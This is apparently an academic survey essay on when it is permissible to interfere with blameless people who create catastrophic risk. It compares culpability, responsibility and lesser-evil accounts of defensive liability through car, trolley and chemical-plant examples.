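# When it is legitimate to stop people who blamelessly put others at risk of catastrophe

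## The question, a standard example and the main terms

The ethics of defensive force is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when one person may harm another to ward off a danger. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists accepts that a victim may fight off a murderer. Cases in which the dangerous person is blameless are harder. Someone may unknowingly carry an infection, run a chemical plant that explodes even though they followed every safety rule, or develop a technology that good evidence suggests is safe but that turns out to be dangerous. Such people can put many others at risk despite taking every reasonable precaution. When may a regulator, a rival state or a private person stop them, by what means, and what do those who step in owe the people they stop?

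Philosophers usually start with a much smaller case, involving a car. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, describes a man who keeps his car in good repair and always drives cautiously. One day freak circumstances send the car out of control towards a pedestrian. It will kill her unless she blows it up, with him inside, using an explosive she happens to be carrying. McMahan thinks most people's intuitions about this case are too weak to test a theory against, and that they need a theory to work out what to think about it.

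### Fault, choice and bad luck

The case is different if the driver is drunk, is texting or never learned to drive. *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (Burri 2020) treats such lapses as breaches of the duties of care that come with driving. A driver who commits one without a weighty reason acts negligently if he ought to have known better, or recklessly if he did know and went ahead. He is then *culpable*, meaning blameworthy for acting with malice, recklessness or negligence without a full excuse. His culpability makes it much easier to justify the pedestrian's defending herself.

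In another version of the case, there is no driver. Instead, a tornado picks up a person and hurls them at the pedestrian, as in an example from *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (Bazargan 2014). She will still die unless she uses force, but the person hurled at her made no choice that led to the threat.

The careful driver is an intermediate case between the drunk and the tornado's victim. He is blameless, but he chose to drive, and everyone knows that even well-kept cars sometimes kill people. He is *morally responsible* in a thin sense that doesn't require blame, because he freely chose an act that he could foresee might wrongfully harm others. Burri gives three conditions for this kind of responsibility: the agent must be of sound mind, be in control of what she is doing, and be able to foresee that her act might wrongfully harm others. The person in the tornado fails the second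 condition. A homeowner fails the third if he flips a light switch and, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, sets off a lightning flash that kills a neighbour.

"Could foresee" is ambiguous, though. Burri points out that the driver and the homeowner would both be astonished to learn what they are about to do, so in one ordinary sense neither could foresee it. But if it is enough to be able to conceive of the harm, both could. Burri instead asks whether a person may do the activity only while observing certain duties of care, which is true of driving but not of flipping a light switch.

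A *non-culpable threat* is anyone who endangers others without being blameworthy, such as the careful driver or the person in the tornado. An *innocent threat* is a non-culpable threat who is also not responsible in the thin sense, such as the person in the tornado or the homeowner. A *bystander* plays no causal part in the threat. Writers use different terms for these categories. McMahan calls the careful driver an "innocent threat" and the person in the tornado a "nonresponsible threat". Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1991 article on self-defence shaped much of the modern debate, calls the driver an "innocent aggressor" and the person in the tornado an "innocent threat". Wallerstein (2005) warns that some people use "innocent aggressor" for both.

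The philosopher Derek Parfit would say that the careful driver did wrong by driving in one sense but not in another. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it is wrong given the facts, and wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it is wrong given what the agent has good reason to believe. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, illustrates the difference with a baby's piece of candy that, unknown to anyone present, contains poison. An adult who kindly lets the baby keep it does wrong in the fact-relative sense but not in the evidence-relative sense. An adult who throws it in the dirt for fun saves the baby's life but does wrong in the evidence-relative sense.

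The careful driver is like the kind adult. His trip is wrong in the fact-relative sense because it will kill someone who has done nothing to lose her right to live, but it was permissible given what he knew. The drunk driver's trip is wrong in both senses. The person in the tornado performs no act, so there is nothing to judge. Bazargan accepts that some readers will find "wrong" an odd word for a blameless accident, and is willing to say instead that the trip has bad consequences and no good ones to make up for them.

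### Two ways to justify harming someone

Suppose the pedestrian throws her explosive and the careful driver dies. She might argue in her defence that he was liable to be killed. A person is *liable to defensive harm* when he has lost the right that others not harm him in a given way to avert a threat, so that the harm does not wrong him. Liability is weaker than desert because, as McMahan explains, desert gives a reason to harm someone even when nobody needs to suffer, and liability does not. It also differs from legal liability to pay damages. McMahan thinks the careful driver is liable to lethal force, but notes that if the car had merely injured the pedestrian, the driver would not have been liable in tort, the branch of law that deals with compensation for injuries.

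The alternative is a *lesser-evil justification*, which permits infringing the rights of someone who has not lost them because doing so averts far greater harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates it with the well-known runaway trolley. An engineer diverts the trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one workman. The workman is a bystander, and the engineer infringes his right not to be killed, but many people think the engineer may still divert the trolley.

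Which justification applies affects, among other things, how much harm a defender may do. A defender may do more harm to a liable attacker than the attacker was threatening to do. Ferzan (2012) holds in *Culpable Aggression* that when attackers are culpable, their numbers do not count, and the defender may kill as many of them as she needs to. A lesser-evil justification does depend on numbers, and can justify killing one to save five but not killing one to save one. So if the careful driver has kept his rights in full, the pedestrian cannot appeal to the lesser evil, because killing him would save only her.

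A liable attacker may not fight back, and third parties may help only the defender. But if the workman on the side track has a grenade and could destroy the switch before the trolley turns, killing the engineer, many people feel that he may do so. The philosopher Helen Frowe disagrees. She argues that if the engineer is morally required to turn the trolley, the workman cannot also be permitted to prevent it.

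The two cases also differ over compensation. Nobody owes a liable attacker anything for his injuries, whereas most people think that someone harmed as the lesser evil has a claim. But a claim to compensation does not bring with it a right to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government that knocks down houses to build a road. The government owes the owners money, but it does not follow that they may hold off the demolition crew by force. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, gives a private example, in which a badly injured walker breaks a window to get into an empty cabin for bandages. The walker acts rightly but still has to pay for the window, and the owner would have had no right to keep the walker out if he had been at home. Someone whom the authorities stop from doing something dangerous could be in the same position as the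 cabin owner, obliged to put up with it but entitled to compensation.

Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, divides these consequences in another way, separating the loss of a right from the loss of the perks that normally go with it, such as the standing to complain or to claim compensation. A bluffer who waves an unloaded gun might keep the right but lose the perks. Liability and lesser-evil justifications can also be combined. On Bazargan's proposal, a person is liable to no more than the harm he threatens multiplied by his degree of responsibility for it. If the careful driver bears a tenth of full responsibility for a death, he is liable to no more than a tenth of that harm, and any harm beyond that needs a lesser-evil justification.

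Whichever justification she relies on, the pedestrian has to respect two limits. *Necessity* requires that no less harmful means would avert the threat without an unreasonable burden. If she can step out of the way, she may not throw the explosive. Necessity also depends on the odds. Suppose killing an attacker gives the victim a 0.9 chance of survival and breaking his arm gives her a 0.1 chance. Killing him then seems necessary, but if breaking his arm gave her a 0.7 chance, perhaps it would not be. It also matters who bears the harm. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan holds that the victim should break a liable attacker's arm rather than inflict a smaller injury on a bystander. The burden that counts as reasonable may also be greater when the threat is blameless. McMahan thinks that if the pedestrian could save herself in a way that left both her and the careful driver with nonfatal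 injuries, she might have to do that rather than kill him.

*Proportionality* requires that the harm done in defence not be too great relative to the harm it averts. Using a flamethrower on someone to avoid a slap is disproportionate even if there is no other way to avoid it. McMahan distinguishes "narrow" proportionality, which limits the harm a defender may do to a liable person, from "wide" proportionality, which limits the harm she may do to everyone else and requires that it be the lesser evil. Several philosophers, including McMahan, hold that the narrow limit is lower for people who are less to blame. Jonathan Quong disagrees and holds that the limit depends on the importance of the threatened right.

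### From one pedestrian to everyone

In the standard example, the car will certainly kill the pedestrian, she is the only person in danger, and she can stop it only by killing the driver. Most cases that regulators and governments face differ in all three respects.

First, the harm is only probable. If an activity has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing disaster and an authority stops a hundred people from engaging in it, on average ninety-nine of them would never have hurt anyone. This is awkward for any theory that ties liability to what would in fact have happened, as McMahan's does. On his view, when one careful driver's car goes out of control and heads for another careful driver, only the first is liable, although both imposed the same risk. An authority that acts early therefore cannot tell who is liable, and neither can the people it stops. The authority also has only evidence to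 go on, so it may itself turn out to be a non-culpable threat to people who were never going to do any harm. Most of the philosophical literature sets this problem aside and asks what is permissible given all the facts, although work on uncertainty is growing.

The harm might also fall on thousands of people, or on everyone alive. With that many people at risk, the lesser-evil justification can apply again, even after a heavy discount for probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But each individual faces only a one-in-a-million risk, and people impose risks of that size on one another all the time. Philosophers disagree about which figure should count. The usual way to handle accidents is to let people go ahead and make them pay for any damage afterwards. This fails for very large disasters, because it requires that whoever caused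 the damage can afford to pay for it and that someone survives to be compensated.

Finally, stopping someone need not mean killing them. *Interference* is any act that stops or limits what someone is doing against their will, and it comes in very different strengths:

1. Inspection: officials look at the work and demand records, and the work goes on.
2. Licensing: the work may go on only under conditions that an authority sets, and the authority may refuse or withdraw the licence.
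3. Injunction: a court orders a particular person or firm to stop, on pain of fines or prison.
4. Seizure: the authorities take away or disable the equipment.
5. Detention: they lock up the people who do the work.
6. Armed force: they attack the people or the site.

The order from milder to harsher steps is rough, since losing a licence can ruin a company, while a night in a cell may do a person very little harm. The milder steps also depend on the harsher ones, because someone who ignores an inspector and then a court will eventually have to deal with the police. In armed force between states, a *preemptive* attack is one on an enemy about to strike, and a *preventive* attack is one on a state that might strike or become dangerous later.

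Philosophers of defence have written mostly about killing, the top of this scale. McMahan says that much of the theory of killing also applies to lesser harms. It probably does, but while everyone starts with a right not to be killed, it is far less obvious that anyone starts with a right to a licence.

There are five competing views on when it is legitimate to interfere with blameless people. The strictest is that only people who treat others wrongly lose their protection, so the careful driver keeps his protection. McMahan and others think a person can also lose it by freely choosing to run a foreseeable risk, as the driver did. Thomson thinks posing the threat is enough, even for someone being carried by a tornado, and quarantine may rest on a similar idea. Robert Nozick argued that a community may forbid risky acts if it compensates the people it stops. On the last view, interference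 is legitimate if the danger is big enough, even when nobody has lost any right.

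## The view that only people who treat others wrongly lose their protection

On the strictest of the five views, the careful driver has the same right not to be killed as anyone else, even while his car is heading for the pedestrian. The view has two main versions. Kimberly Ferzan, a philosopher of criminal law, holds that people lose their protection only by acting culpably. Jonathan Quong holds that people lose it by treating someone as if that person lacked rights he or she has, which can be done blamelessly.

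### Culpable aggression

On Ferzan's account, a person can become liable to lethal force in two ways. The first is to set out to kill someone purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, without a justification or excuse, when the victim can survive only by killing the aggressor. The second is to do something, also without a justification or excuse, that one knows might make a person believe they are under such an attack. The bluffer with the unloaded gun is liable in the second way, and a government that pretends to have a weapon ready to fire presumably is too.

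Both ways require awareness, so Ferzan's standard of culpability excludes negligence and is narrower than the usual one. It belongs to a wider theory of blame that she developed with the legal theorist Larry Alexander. Simons explains in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* that they think criminal liability should always require conscious awareness of risk. They were still answering a challenge about negligence in *A Reply to Our Critics* (2022). Tadros doubts in *Causation, Culpability and Liability* that negligent people are blameless.

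The disagreement would matter a good deal to a regulator. Suppose a chemical plant manager has never looked into what would happen if a cooling pump failed, and it has never occurred to him that he should. Most people would call him culpable, but on Ferzan's account he has done nothing to lose his protection.

Ferzan (2016), in *Forfeiture and Self-Defense*, explains why culpability matters so much by treating the loss of a right as the fitting result of a choice. An attacker acts as if his victim had no right against him, while relying on his own rights to stop her from hitting back. If he kept those rights, his wrongdoing would leave him with more protection than she has. The careful driver isn't trying to gain that kind of advantage. He knew that driving carries some risk, but Ferzan asks whether the loss is fitting, not whether he could have predicted it. An attacker, for example, loses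 the same rights whether or not victims in his country carry guns.

Ferzan argues that an aggressor loses only his claims against injuries that the defender knows will prevent a culpable violation of rights, not "the right to life". Suppose a plant owner is recklessly about to poison a town, and a business rival who knows nothing about the poison burns the plant down. The fire saves the town, but the owner had not lost any right against the rival.

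On this view, a defender cannot appeal to liability when the dangerous person is blameless. In Ferzan's earlier work, as McMahan describes it, the threatening person must be culpable, and a defender's reasonable but mistaken belief is not enough. Violence against an innocent person might be excusable, but it isn't justified. Ferzan's later work may give the pedestrian more freedom to defend herself, since Tadros cites it for the view that she and the careful driver may attack each other.

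*Defensive Liability* (Burri 2021) explains why it would be unfair to make the driver liable. Burri thinks that when someone loses a right, others should be able to explain to him why he, rather than the person he endangers, should suffer the harm. They can tell a culpable attacker that he was doing something morally wrong, and that nobody would be in danger if he had behaved as he should. They can tell someone the wind has picked up only that he was unlucky. The careful driver, unlike him, chose to drive, but given what he knew, there was nothing he ought to have done differently, so it is hard to see how his choice could make him lose his right to live.

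Burri doesn't go quite as far as Ferzan. Suppose a gunman orders a man to kill a stranger, and the man is so frightened that nobody could blame him for obeying. Burri thinks the stranger may still treat the man as liable, because the man can see that he is acting wrongly. On Burri's proposal, people become liable when they act impermissibly in light of their evidence or their beliefs, and the act threatens harm that the facts don't justify. The careful driver keeps his protection here too.

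### Acting as if someone had no rights

In *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), Quong says he thinks that blameless people can sometimes be liable. In his main example, a man's car breaks down on a stormy night and he knocks at the nearest house. He doesn't know that his identical twin, a serial killer, has escaped from prison and is hiding nearby. The authorities have warned the householder that the killer attacks everyone he meets, so the householder opens the door and lunges at the visitor with a knife. Quong thinks the visitor may use force against the householder, even though the householder is blameless.

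*Mortal Mistakes* (Christie 2022) examines in detail the definition behind this verdict. Under that definition, a person becomes liable if what he does is permissible on his evidence only on the assumption that someone else lacks a right, and that other person in fact has the right and now faces a threat to it. Stabbing the visitor would be permissible only if the visitor had lost his right not to be stabbed, and he hadn't. Quong thinks that if someone has to bear the harm from a mistake like this, it should be the person who made it. A driver who speeds to get to the cinema is similarly liable, because his driving would be acceptable only if pedestrians had no right against that much risk. The careful driver is not liable, because he doesn't rely on any such assumption about the pedestrian.

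Quong offers two other cases in which he thinks blameless people are liable. In one, terrorists kidnap a man's son and threaten to torture and kill the son unless the father kills ten innocent officials. In the other, a regime convinces a group of young soldiers that a village of civilians is a terrorist camp, and peacekeepers can stop them from shelling it only by killing more soldiers than there are villagers. Quong thinks the peacekeepers should kill the soldiers.

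Christie defends the culpability account against all three examples. The father may well be blameworthy, and criminal law does not usually accept duress as a defence to murder. The householder seems rash, since a sensible person would lock the door rather than open it and stab an unarmed stranger. And people may side with the villagers because they think it is worse to kill civilians than soldiers. These replies weaken the examples more than they weaken Quong's point, because someone could change the householder example so that he takes more care.

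Christie also offers his own counterexample. A man stands by a switch as a runaway trolley approaches. The evidence suggests that it will kill five people unless he diverts it towards a woman on a side track. He pulls the switch to kill the woman, whom he hates, and gives no thought to the five. In fact, the five were never in danger. Given the evidence, he had a lesser-evil justification, which doesn't depend on the woman's lacking any rights, so he isn't liable on Quong's definition. Ferzan's account gives the more plausible answer.

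Burri objects that the householder loses his right to live through bad luck, since he did what was permissible on his evidence. Quong accepts that his account leaves room for bad luck, and compares people who use defensive force to gamblers, because they know they may be wrong about the other person's rights. Christie replies that a gambler can decline to play, but someone who believes there is a killer at the door can't easily decline to use force.

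Quong also holds that people have a right against an act only if they can reasonably demand that others not do it. Burri doubts that anyone could reasonably demand that the householder hold back, unless there were a way to clear up his mistake. Other critics conclude that, by Quong's own standard, the visitor never had a right against the attack. Quong answers that whether people have a right in the first place depends on what they can reasonably ask of one another, but whether someone has lost it depends only on what he has done, which gives him control over whether he keeps it. The visitor did nothing to lose his right. The critics respond that people really want control over their lives, which they can lack because they have too few rights to begin with.

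### Why careful driving passes the test

On Quong's view, the pedestrian has no right that the careful driver stay at home because careful driving in general is a permissible practice. Its risks don't fall disproportionately on some groups, and the harm it does is incidental, meaning that nobody needs the harm to get what they want from driving. The risk is also acceptable given the benefits to everyone, including people without cars, who get lifts from friends, take buses and buy things that arrive by lorry. Since drivers can't tell in advance which trip will kill someone, they could be sure of killing nobody only if they gave up driving.

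Quong treats some activities, such as keeping tigers, as abnormally risky. These activities might be permissible only if the costs can be spread fairly, such as through a tax that funds compensation for victims.

Critics object that Quong compares the risk of one trip with the benefits of all trips. If the road is icy, Quong looks at the danger of driving on that road that day. But the benefits he counts include deliveries and bus services, which the driver's trip to the cinema does nothing to provide. A surgeon may turn on a light to save a patient even if faulty wiring creates a one-in-a-hundred chance of burning someone else. That doesn't entitle a person at home to impose the same risk to light the hall. Similarly, a man who drives very carefully to his wife's house to murder her can't justify the risk to pedestrians by citing the benefits of other people's trips.

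A defender of the practice could say that checking every driver's reasons would be too expensive and intrusive. That may be a good reason not to stop people from taking unjustified risks, but it doesn't make the risks justified.

The requirement that everyone benefit makes ordinary hobbies harder to defend. Suppose a horse rider has the same one-in-100,000 chance of threatening a pedestrian's life as the careful driver, and enjoys the outing as much. The benefits of riding go mostly to riders, so the rider has a weaker defence than the driver under Quong's test. The critics find this arbitrary, since the pedestrian faces the same risk for the same sort of reason. Quong can appeal to a longer list of considerations, including how important the activity is, how great a sacrifice it would be to give up, and how easily each side could have avoided the situation. But playing frisbee in a park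 also seems hard to justify by those considerations, and few people would forbid it.

A regulator using the test would also have to decide which practice an act belongs to. Chemical manufacturing benefits nearly everyone, but running a plant next to a town puts most of the risk on its residents. The same plant might pass under the first description and fail under the second, and this difficulty will also come up with AI.

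The condition that harm be incidental rules out Russian roulette, where risk is the purpose of the game, and the householder's attack, where stabbing the visitor is a means to safety. It works less well for Christie's man at the switch, who wants the woman dead, although on the evidence her death would be a side effect of saving five people. Quong holds that our rights against harm do not depend on other people's intentions, so it is unclear how he could count the man's motive against him.

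Even if careful driving passes, the driver may still lose his protection. Suppose a driver's brakes fail through no fault of his own and his car rolls towards a neighbour's fence. The neighbour had no right to demand that he never drive, but most people would expect him to pay for any damage to the fence. Critics of Quong add that she would be allowed to damage his car to stop it from hitting the fence. In their view, a pedestrian likewise has no right to demand that the driver stay at home, but she does have a right not to be run over by him. They think he may drive only if he is willing to bear the consequences when something goes wrong. This is close to McMahan's view.

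Quong rejects this alternative, partly because he denies that liability to defensive force is about sharing harm fairly. He also thinks force is a poor way to shift harm, because many victims can't defend themselves. If shifting the harm is what makes an activity permissible, and it works in only 40 percent of cases, it seems that people should not be allowed to run the risk in the other 60 percent. Finally, tort law makes people pay for damage from abnormally dangerous activities even when they are not at fault, but Quong doesn't think this shows that the activities would be impermissible without that rule.

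The critics answer the second point by saying that victims may use force or claim compensation, and that it is enough if most victims can do one or the other. That seems reasonable for cars, but it is much less reassuring for a disaster that victims cannot stop and nobody could afford to compensate. There, the critics' own condition would count against running the risk at all, unless the benefits were of a kind that excused people from bearing the cost.

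### What the authorities may still do

Under both Ferzan's view and Quong's, officials can still act when blameless people put others at risk, because some measures don't infringe anyone's rights. Officials can move residents away from a plant, pay its owner to close it, or refuse a licence that the owner had no right to.

Blameless people also have duties that others may enforce. Tadros describes a man whom a hit man is about to kill, and a bystander who could prevent the killing but would suffer a minor injury. Tadros argues that the victim may force her to help, perhaps only after trying to persuade her, and that he does not wrong her by doing so, because she had a duty to rescue him anyway. Libertarians would disagree. But if Tadros is right about a bystander, a regulator could presumably require at least as much of someone whose own plant creates the danger. That might justify an inspection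 or a short shutdown, but it would not justify killing the owner or imprisoning him for years.

Harsher measures need a lesser-evil justification, a kind of justification that Christie and Quong both accept. Quong also thinks that harming people who are not liable is sometimes permissible on other grounds, including a personal permission to save one's own life. Burri points out that such a permission doesn't extend to third parties, so a regulator can't rely on it.

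Warnings can change the situation more easily. Suppose an inspector shows the plant manager that the cooling pump is failing, and he keeps the plant running because he wants his bonus. He now knows about the risk and has no good reason to take it, so he is reckless by Ferzan's standard. Quong would say that he is treating the neighbours as if they had no right against the danger. Once warned, the manager must either stop the plant or lose some of his protection.

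A warning has this effect only if it gives the person good reason to believe it. In another of Quong's cases, a man is about to press a button on his phone. Someone with an advanced degree in electronics could see that the phone might have become a detonator, but the man has no such training and can't foresee the danger. Christie adds that a stranger who knows about the bomb may not be able to tell whether the man is an expert, and so whether he is liable. A clear warning helps with both problems, because the man hears about the danger and the stranger knows that he has.

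If the man has strong evidence that the warning is wrong, he may remain blameless when he carries on. On Ferzan's account, he may keep his protection even if he foolishly fails to take in the warning, since that could be mere negligence. An authority that wanted to rely on warnings would therefore have to show its evidence and listen to the reply.

### The victim is blameless too

The main objection to all these views is that the pedestrian, who was only walking down the street, is at least as innocent as the driver. If he keeps his full protection, a passer-by who could save her by shooting at the car is not permitted to do so, and she suffers all the harm from a trip that he chose to make. Burri acknowledges that culpability accounts give potential victims comparatively weak protection, and that her own proposal has counterintuitive results in cases like that of the duped soldiers. The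 soldiers have good evidence that they are attacking terrorists, so her proposal implies that they are not liable, and the villagers are left to suffer the harm that results from the regime's lie.

Burri also gives the best answer. If the driver isn't liable and the pedestrian dies, her death is terrible luck, but she kept the same moral status and rights as everyone else. Making the driver liable means telling him that others no longer owe him the consideration they owe everyone else, although he did nothing wrong.

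This answer explains what the driver could complain about, but it is less convincing as a reply to the pedestrian. She dies whether or not anyone has lowered her status, and a rule that forbids passers-by to save her also needs a justification she could accept.

The objection has less force when a blameless person endangers a great many people, because then a lesser-evil justification may apply. But that justification also depends on how likely the harm is. If a plant has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a thousand people, the expected loss is a tenth of a death. That could easily justify making a blameless owner shut the plant for a week, but not killing him.

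## The view that choosing to run a risk is enough

McMahan sides with the pedestrian. The careful driver chose to drive a two-ton car for his own purposes, and she exposed him to no comparable danger. On McMahan's *responsibility account*, that difference is enough to make the driver liable to lethal force.

### An argument from fairness

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Either the driver or the pedestrian will die, and they cannot divide the harm between them.
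2. The pedestrian has done nothing to lose her right to live, and nothing about the facts justifies killing her.
3. The driver freely chose an activity of a kind that he knew could endanger other people, and now it does.
4. When a harm has to fall on one of two people, it is fairer for it to fall on the person responsible for the situation.
5. So the driver is liable to lethal force if nothing milder will save the pedestrian.

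The pedestrian could also have prevented the accident by staying at home, but her walk put nobody else at risk. McMahan admits that this difference has only slight moral significance. It is decisive because one of them has to bear all the harm, much as a lead of a few votes decides an election. He compares the result to strict liability in tort, where people pay for the damage they cause even if they took every care.

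Because liability requires that the facts not justify the harm, some dangerous people aren't liable. McMahan imagines a pilot in a just war who has orders to bomb a military factory near a border. The explosion will kill civilians in the neutral country next door, but destroying the factory is important enough to justify their deaths. He thinks the pilot isn't liable, because people don't lose rights by doing what is in fact justified. The civilians may still shoot the pilot down to save themselves, the pilot may fire on them first, and outsiders should normally not intervene. If a dangerous chemical plant would in fact do enough good to justify the deaths it caused, it seems that a regulator, like those outsiders, should normally not intervene.

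### Who is responsible for a threat

In a case McMahan adapts from Thomson, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff towards a woman below who can't move out of the way. She can save herself only by impaling him on her umbrella. The man isn't liable, because falling is not something he does. McMahan adds that he wouldn't even wrong her by landing on her, any more than a boulder would, so she can't claim the permission the civilians have against the pilot.

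McMahan once thought that anyone who causes harm through a voluntary act is responsible for it to some degree. He changed his mind because of the case of the man whose phone has secretly become a detonator. The man acts freely, but pressing a button on a phone does not normally put anyone at risk, and he has no reason to suspect that this time is different.

Choosing to run a foreseeable risk isn't always enough to make someone liable, either. A murderer's mother chose to have a child, and there was a small chance that the child would grow up to kill someone, but she isn't liable to lethal force when her son attacks. McMahan says this is because having a child doesn't cause the child's later acts in the right way. He can't just require a close causal connection, because an official who writes dishonest arguments for legalising torture seems liable to some defensive harm even though somebody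 else does the torturing. He leaves open which causal connections count. The answer would matter for a large enterprise, where a regulator might need to know whether the investors and suppliers share the owner's responsibility.

McMahan also treats an ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control as liable, because reaching the scene of an accident isn't important enough to justify knowingly killing a pedestrian. The driver seems to have a better claim to protection than someone on the way to the cinema, but McMahan doubts that anyone could draw a principled line between the ambulance and other trips, such as taking a child to the doctor, taking a sick dog to the vet or going to a philosophy colloquium to give a paper.

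Bazargan would spare the ambulance driver. People are better off living where there are ambulances, and he thinks this gives them reason to accept the risk, as if they had agreed to it. The pedestrian then shares enough of the responsibility that nobody has a general permission to kill the driver. He doesn't extend this argument to private cars, because public transport could do the same job with less danger. On his view, the owner of a dangerous plant would need to show that it serves an important public purpose and that nothing safer would serve that purpose.

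### How much harm a responsible person may suffer

McMahan holds that liability rises with responsibility, so it may seem odd that he considers even the careful driver, who bears so little responsibility, liable to be killed.

Quong (2013), in *Proportionality in Defensive Harm*, quotes McMahan's explanation. Suppose two people face a harm, and one is 90 percent responsible for it and the other 10 percent. Ideally they would split it in those proportions. If the harm can't be divided, giving all of it to the more responsible person comes closest, although he may later have a claim to compensation for the extra tenth. The degree of responsibility therefore matters most when the harm can be divided. A regulator can often divide it, for example by closing a plant for a month rather than for good, or by paying part of the cost.

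An invented example shows how liability grows with the danger. Each person's responsibility has a weight between 0, for the man falling from the cliff, and 1, for a murderer. A plant owner who has followed every safety rule has a weight of 0.02. A hidden fault in his plant is about to release poisonous gas. A death counts as one unit of harm, and closing the plant for good would do him 0.1 units of harm. He is liable to harm up to the amount he threatens multiplied by his weight.

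| Deaths the gas would cause | Limit of the owner's liability | Harshest measure within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | A temporary shutdown |
| 5 | 0.1 | Permanent closure |
| 50 | 1 | Killing the owner |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | Killing the owner, with a great deal to spare |

If one life is at stake, the owner's slight responsibility doesn't make him liable even to having his business closed, but if a million are at stake, it makes him liable to almost any harm. These are only upper limits, and the harm must still be necessary. There must also be some limit to what one person can be liable to suffer. McMahan says in *Proportionate Defense* that nobody has ever been liable to years of continuous torture.

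The calculation assumes that harms to different people can be added together. Bazargan makes the same assumption in a similar case, where a careful driver's explosive cargo threatens twenty people. If she is 5 percent responsible, she is liable to as much harm as someone fully responsible for one death, which includes lethal force. He finds this plausible but says he doesn't mean to rule out other ways of combining harms. If we had to weigh the owner's claim against each resident's separately, the owner's limit would stay at 0.02 however many residents there were. Simple addition also allows enough trivial harms to make someone liable to lethal force. If a headache counts as a millionth of a death, threatening fifty million people with headaches would make the owner liable to be killed.

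The owner's weight is even more questionable. An owner who could foresee a leak that might kill a neighbour may have had no reason to foresee one that could kill a city's population, so the same weight may not apply to every death. Bazargan thinks people can measure responsibility only coarsely, perhaps in steps of 5 or 10 percent. At that precision, a weight of 0.02 may be indistinguishable from zero. But when a million lives are at stake, a weight of 0.02 would make the owner liable to almost anything, while a weight of zero would make the owner liable to nothing.

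The example also assumes that the gas will escape. If the chance were one in 10,000, the million deaths would become 100 expected deaths, and the owner's limit would be 2 units. That would still allow killing him, which few people would accept. McMahan's account doesn't allow liability to be calculated from expected deaths anyway. On his view, the owner of a plant that would never have leaked isn't liable to anything, however large the possible disaster.

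The number of people who contribute to a danger also matters. When twenty murderers agree to push a boulder onto someone, Bazargan holds each of them fully responsible for the death. When people act separately and no single contribution makes much difference, he is inclined to hold each responsible only for his own part. By that reasoning, if a hundred factory owners each leaked a little poison into a river without knowing about the others, each would be liable to much less than a single owner who leaked it all.

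### Partial liability and the lesser evil

Bazargan calls the simpler form of the responsibility account draconian, because it lets a defender ignore how slight someone's responsibility is whenever killing is the only way to stop them. His own *complex account* limits liability to the person's share of the threatened harm, so the careful driver keeps his right not to be killed.

Bazargan supposes, for illustration, that people like the driver bear between 5 and 10 percent of full responsibility. A driver at 5 percent is liable to no more harm than someone fully to blame for threatening a harm 5 percent as bad as death, such as a broken wrist. Nobody may kill to prevent a broken wrist. But Bazargan still thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver, because the harm beyond what he is liable to is the lesser evil. McMahan calls this a "combined justification" and accepts that it can make an otherwise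 disproportionate defence permissible.

Killing one person to save one other is hard to justify as the lesser evil. Bazargan supposes that being fully to blame makes people liable to ten times as much harm as they would otherwise be, so the driver's 5 percent becomes 50 percent. If the pedestrian is 20 and would lose 60 years of life, the driver is liable to a harm equal to losing 30 years. The other 30 years need a lesser-evil justification. If that requires the defender to prevent ten times as much harm as she inflicts, she would have to save 300 years of life, but killing the driver would save only 60.

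Bazargan's solution is to give the excess harm less weight when it falls on someone partly responsible. He doesn't say how much less, but on these figures it would have to count for no more than a fifth of its usual weight. This may seem to count the driver's responsibility against him twice. Bazargan replies that whoever dies suffers more harm than they are liable to, but the pedestrian's death would be unfair in a second way, because someone more responsible than she is would escape unharmed.

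McMahan is less sure that harm beyond a person's liability should count for less. He thinks many civilians in a country fighting an unjust war bear a little responsibility for it, and so might be liable to small harms such as the effects of economic sanctions. If any further harm to them also counted for less, harming civilians in war would be easier to justify, which he finds disturbing. He suggests that when people are liable to only a little harm, further harm to them might count for only slightly less. That would protect civilians, but it would also make killing the careful driver harder to justify.

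The complex account deals better with cases where several blameless people threaten the same victim. Suppose several careful drivers lose control at once, and each is about to kill the same pedestrian. Bazargan says nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong for her to kill them all. If each driver is fully liable, it is hard to see why their number should matter. McMahan answers that each death still involves some injustice, and that enough of these injustices could outweigh her claim. Bazargan objects that killing a liable person doesn't wrong him, so there is no injustice to add up. On the complex account, each killing infringes a right, and after a few, killing more drivers is no longer the lesser evil.

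McMahan recognises a similar limit in war. Britain killed about 650 Argentine soldiers to keep the Falkland Islands, which had 1,800 inhabitants. He thinks that if victory had required killing another 100,000, it would have been wrong to kill any of them, and probably none would have been liable to be killed. A regulator might face the same problem on a smaller scale if closing one carefully run plant would be justified but closing a thousand would not.

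The complex account also explains why a defender might owe compensation. When only one life is at stake in the invented example, permanent closure harms the owner by 0.1 units and he is liable to 0.02, so he has a claim to compensation for the other 0.08. When a million lives are at stake, he is liable to the whole harm and has no claim. So the owner is owed less compensation as the disaster he blamelessly threatens gets bigger, which is hard to defend when he has done nothing different.

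Finally, Bazargan thinks the careful driver may be permitted to fight back, since killing him infringes a right he still has. This depends on the view that people may resist even a justified attack on their lives. The permission does not apply if resisting would be catastrophic, so the owner of a plant about to poison a city would not have it.

### Nearly everyone runs some risk

Anyone who goes out in public might have flu without symptoms and pass it to someone frail, who dies. People know this, or ought to, so the flu carrier is more like the careful driver than the man with the phone. If choosing a foreseeable risk is enough for liability, people seem to be risking their right to live whenever they leave the house. As McMahan recognises, a defender of the culpability account could say that people should be liable only when they depart from the norms of ordinary life. The pedestrian might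 still be permitted to kill the driver, just as the civilians may shoot at the pilot, but the driver could then kill her first.

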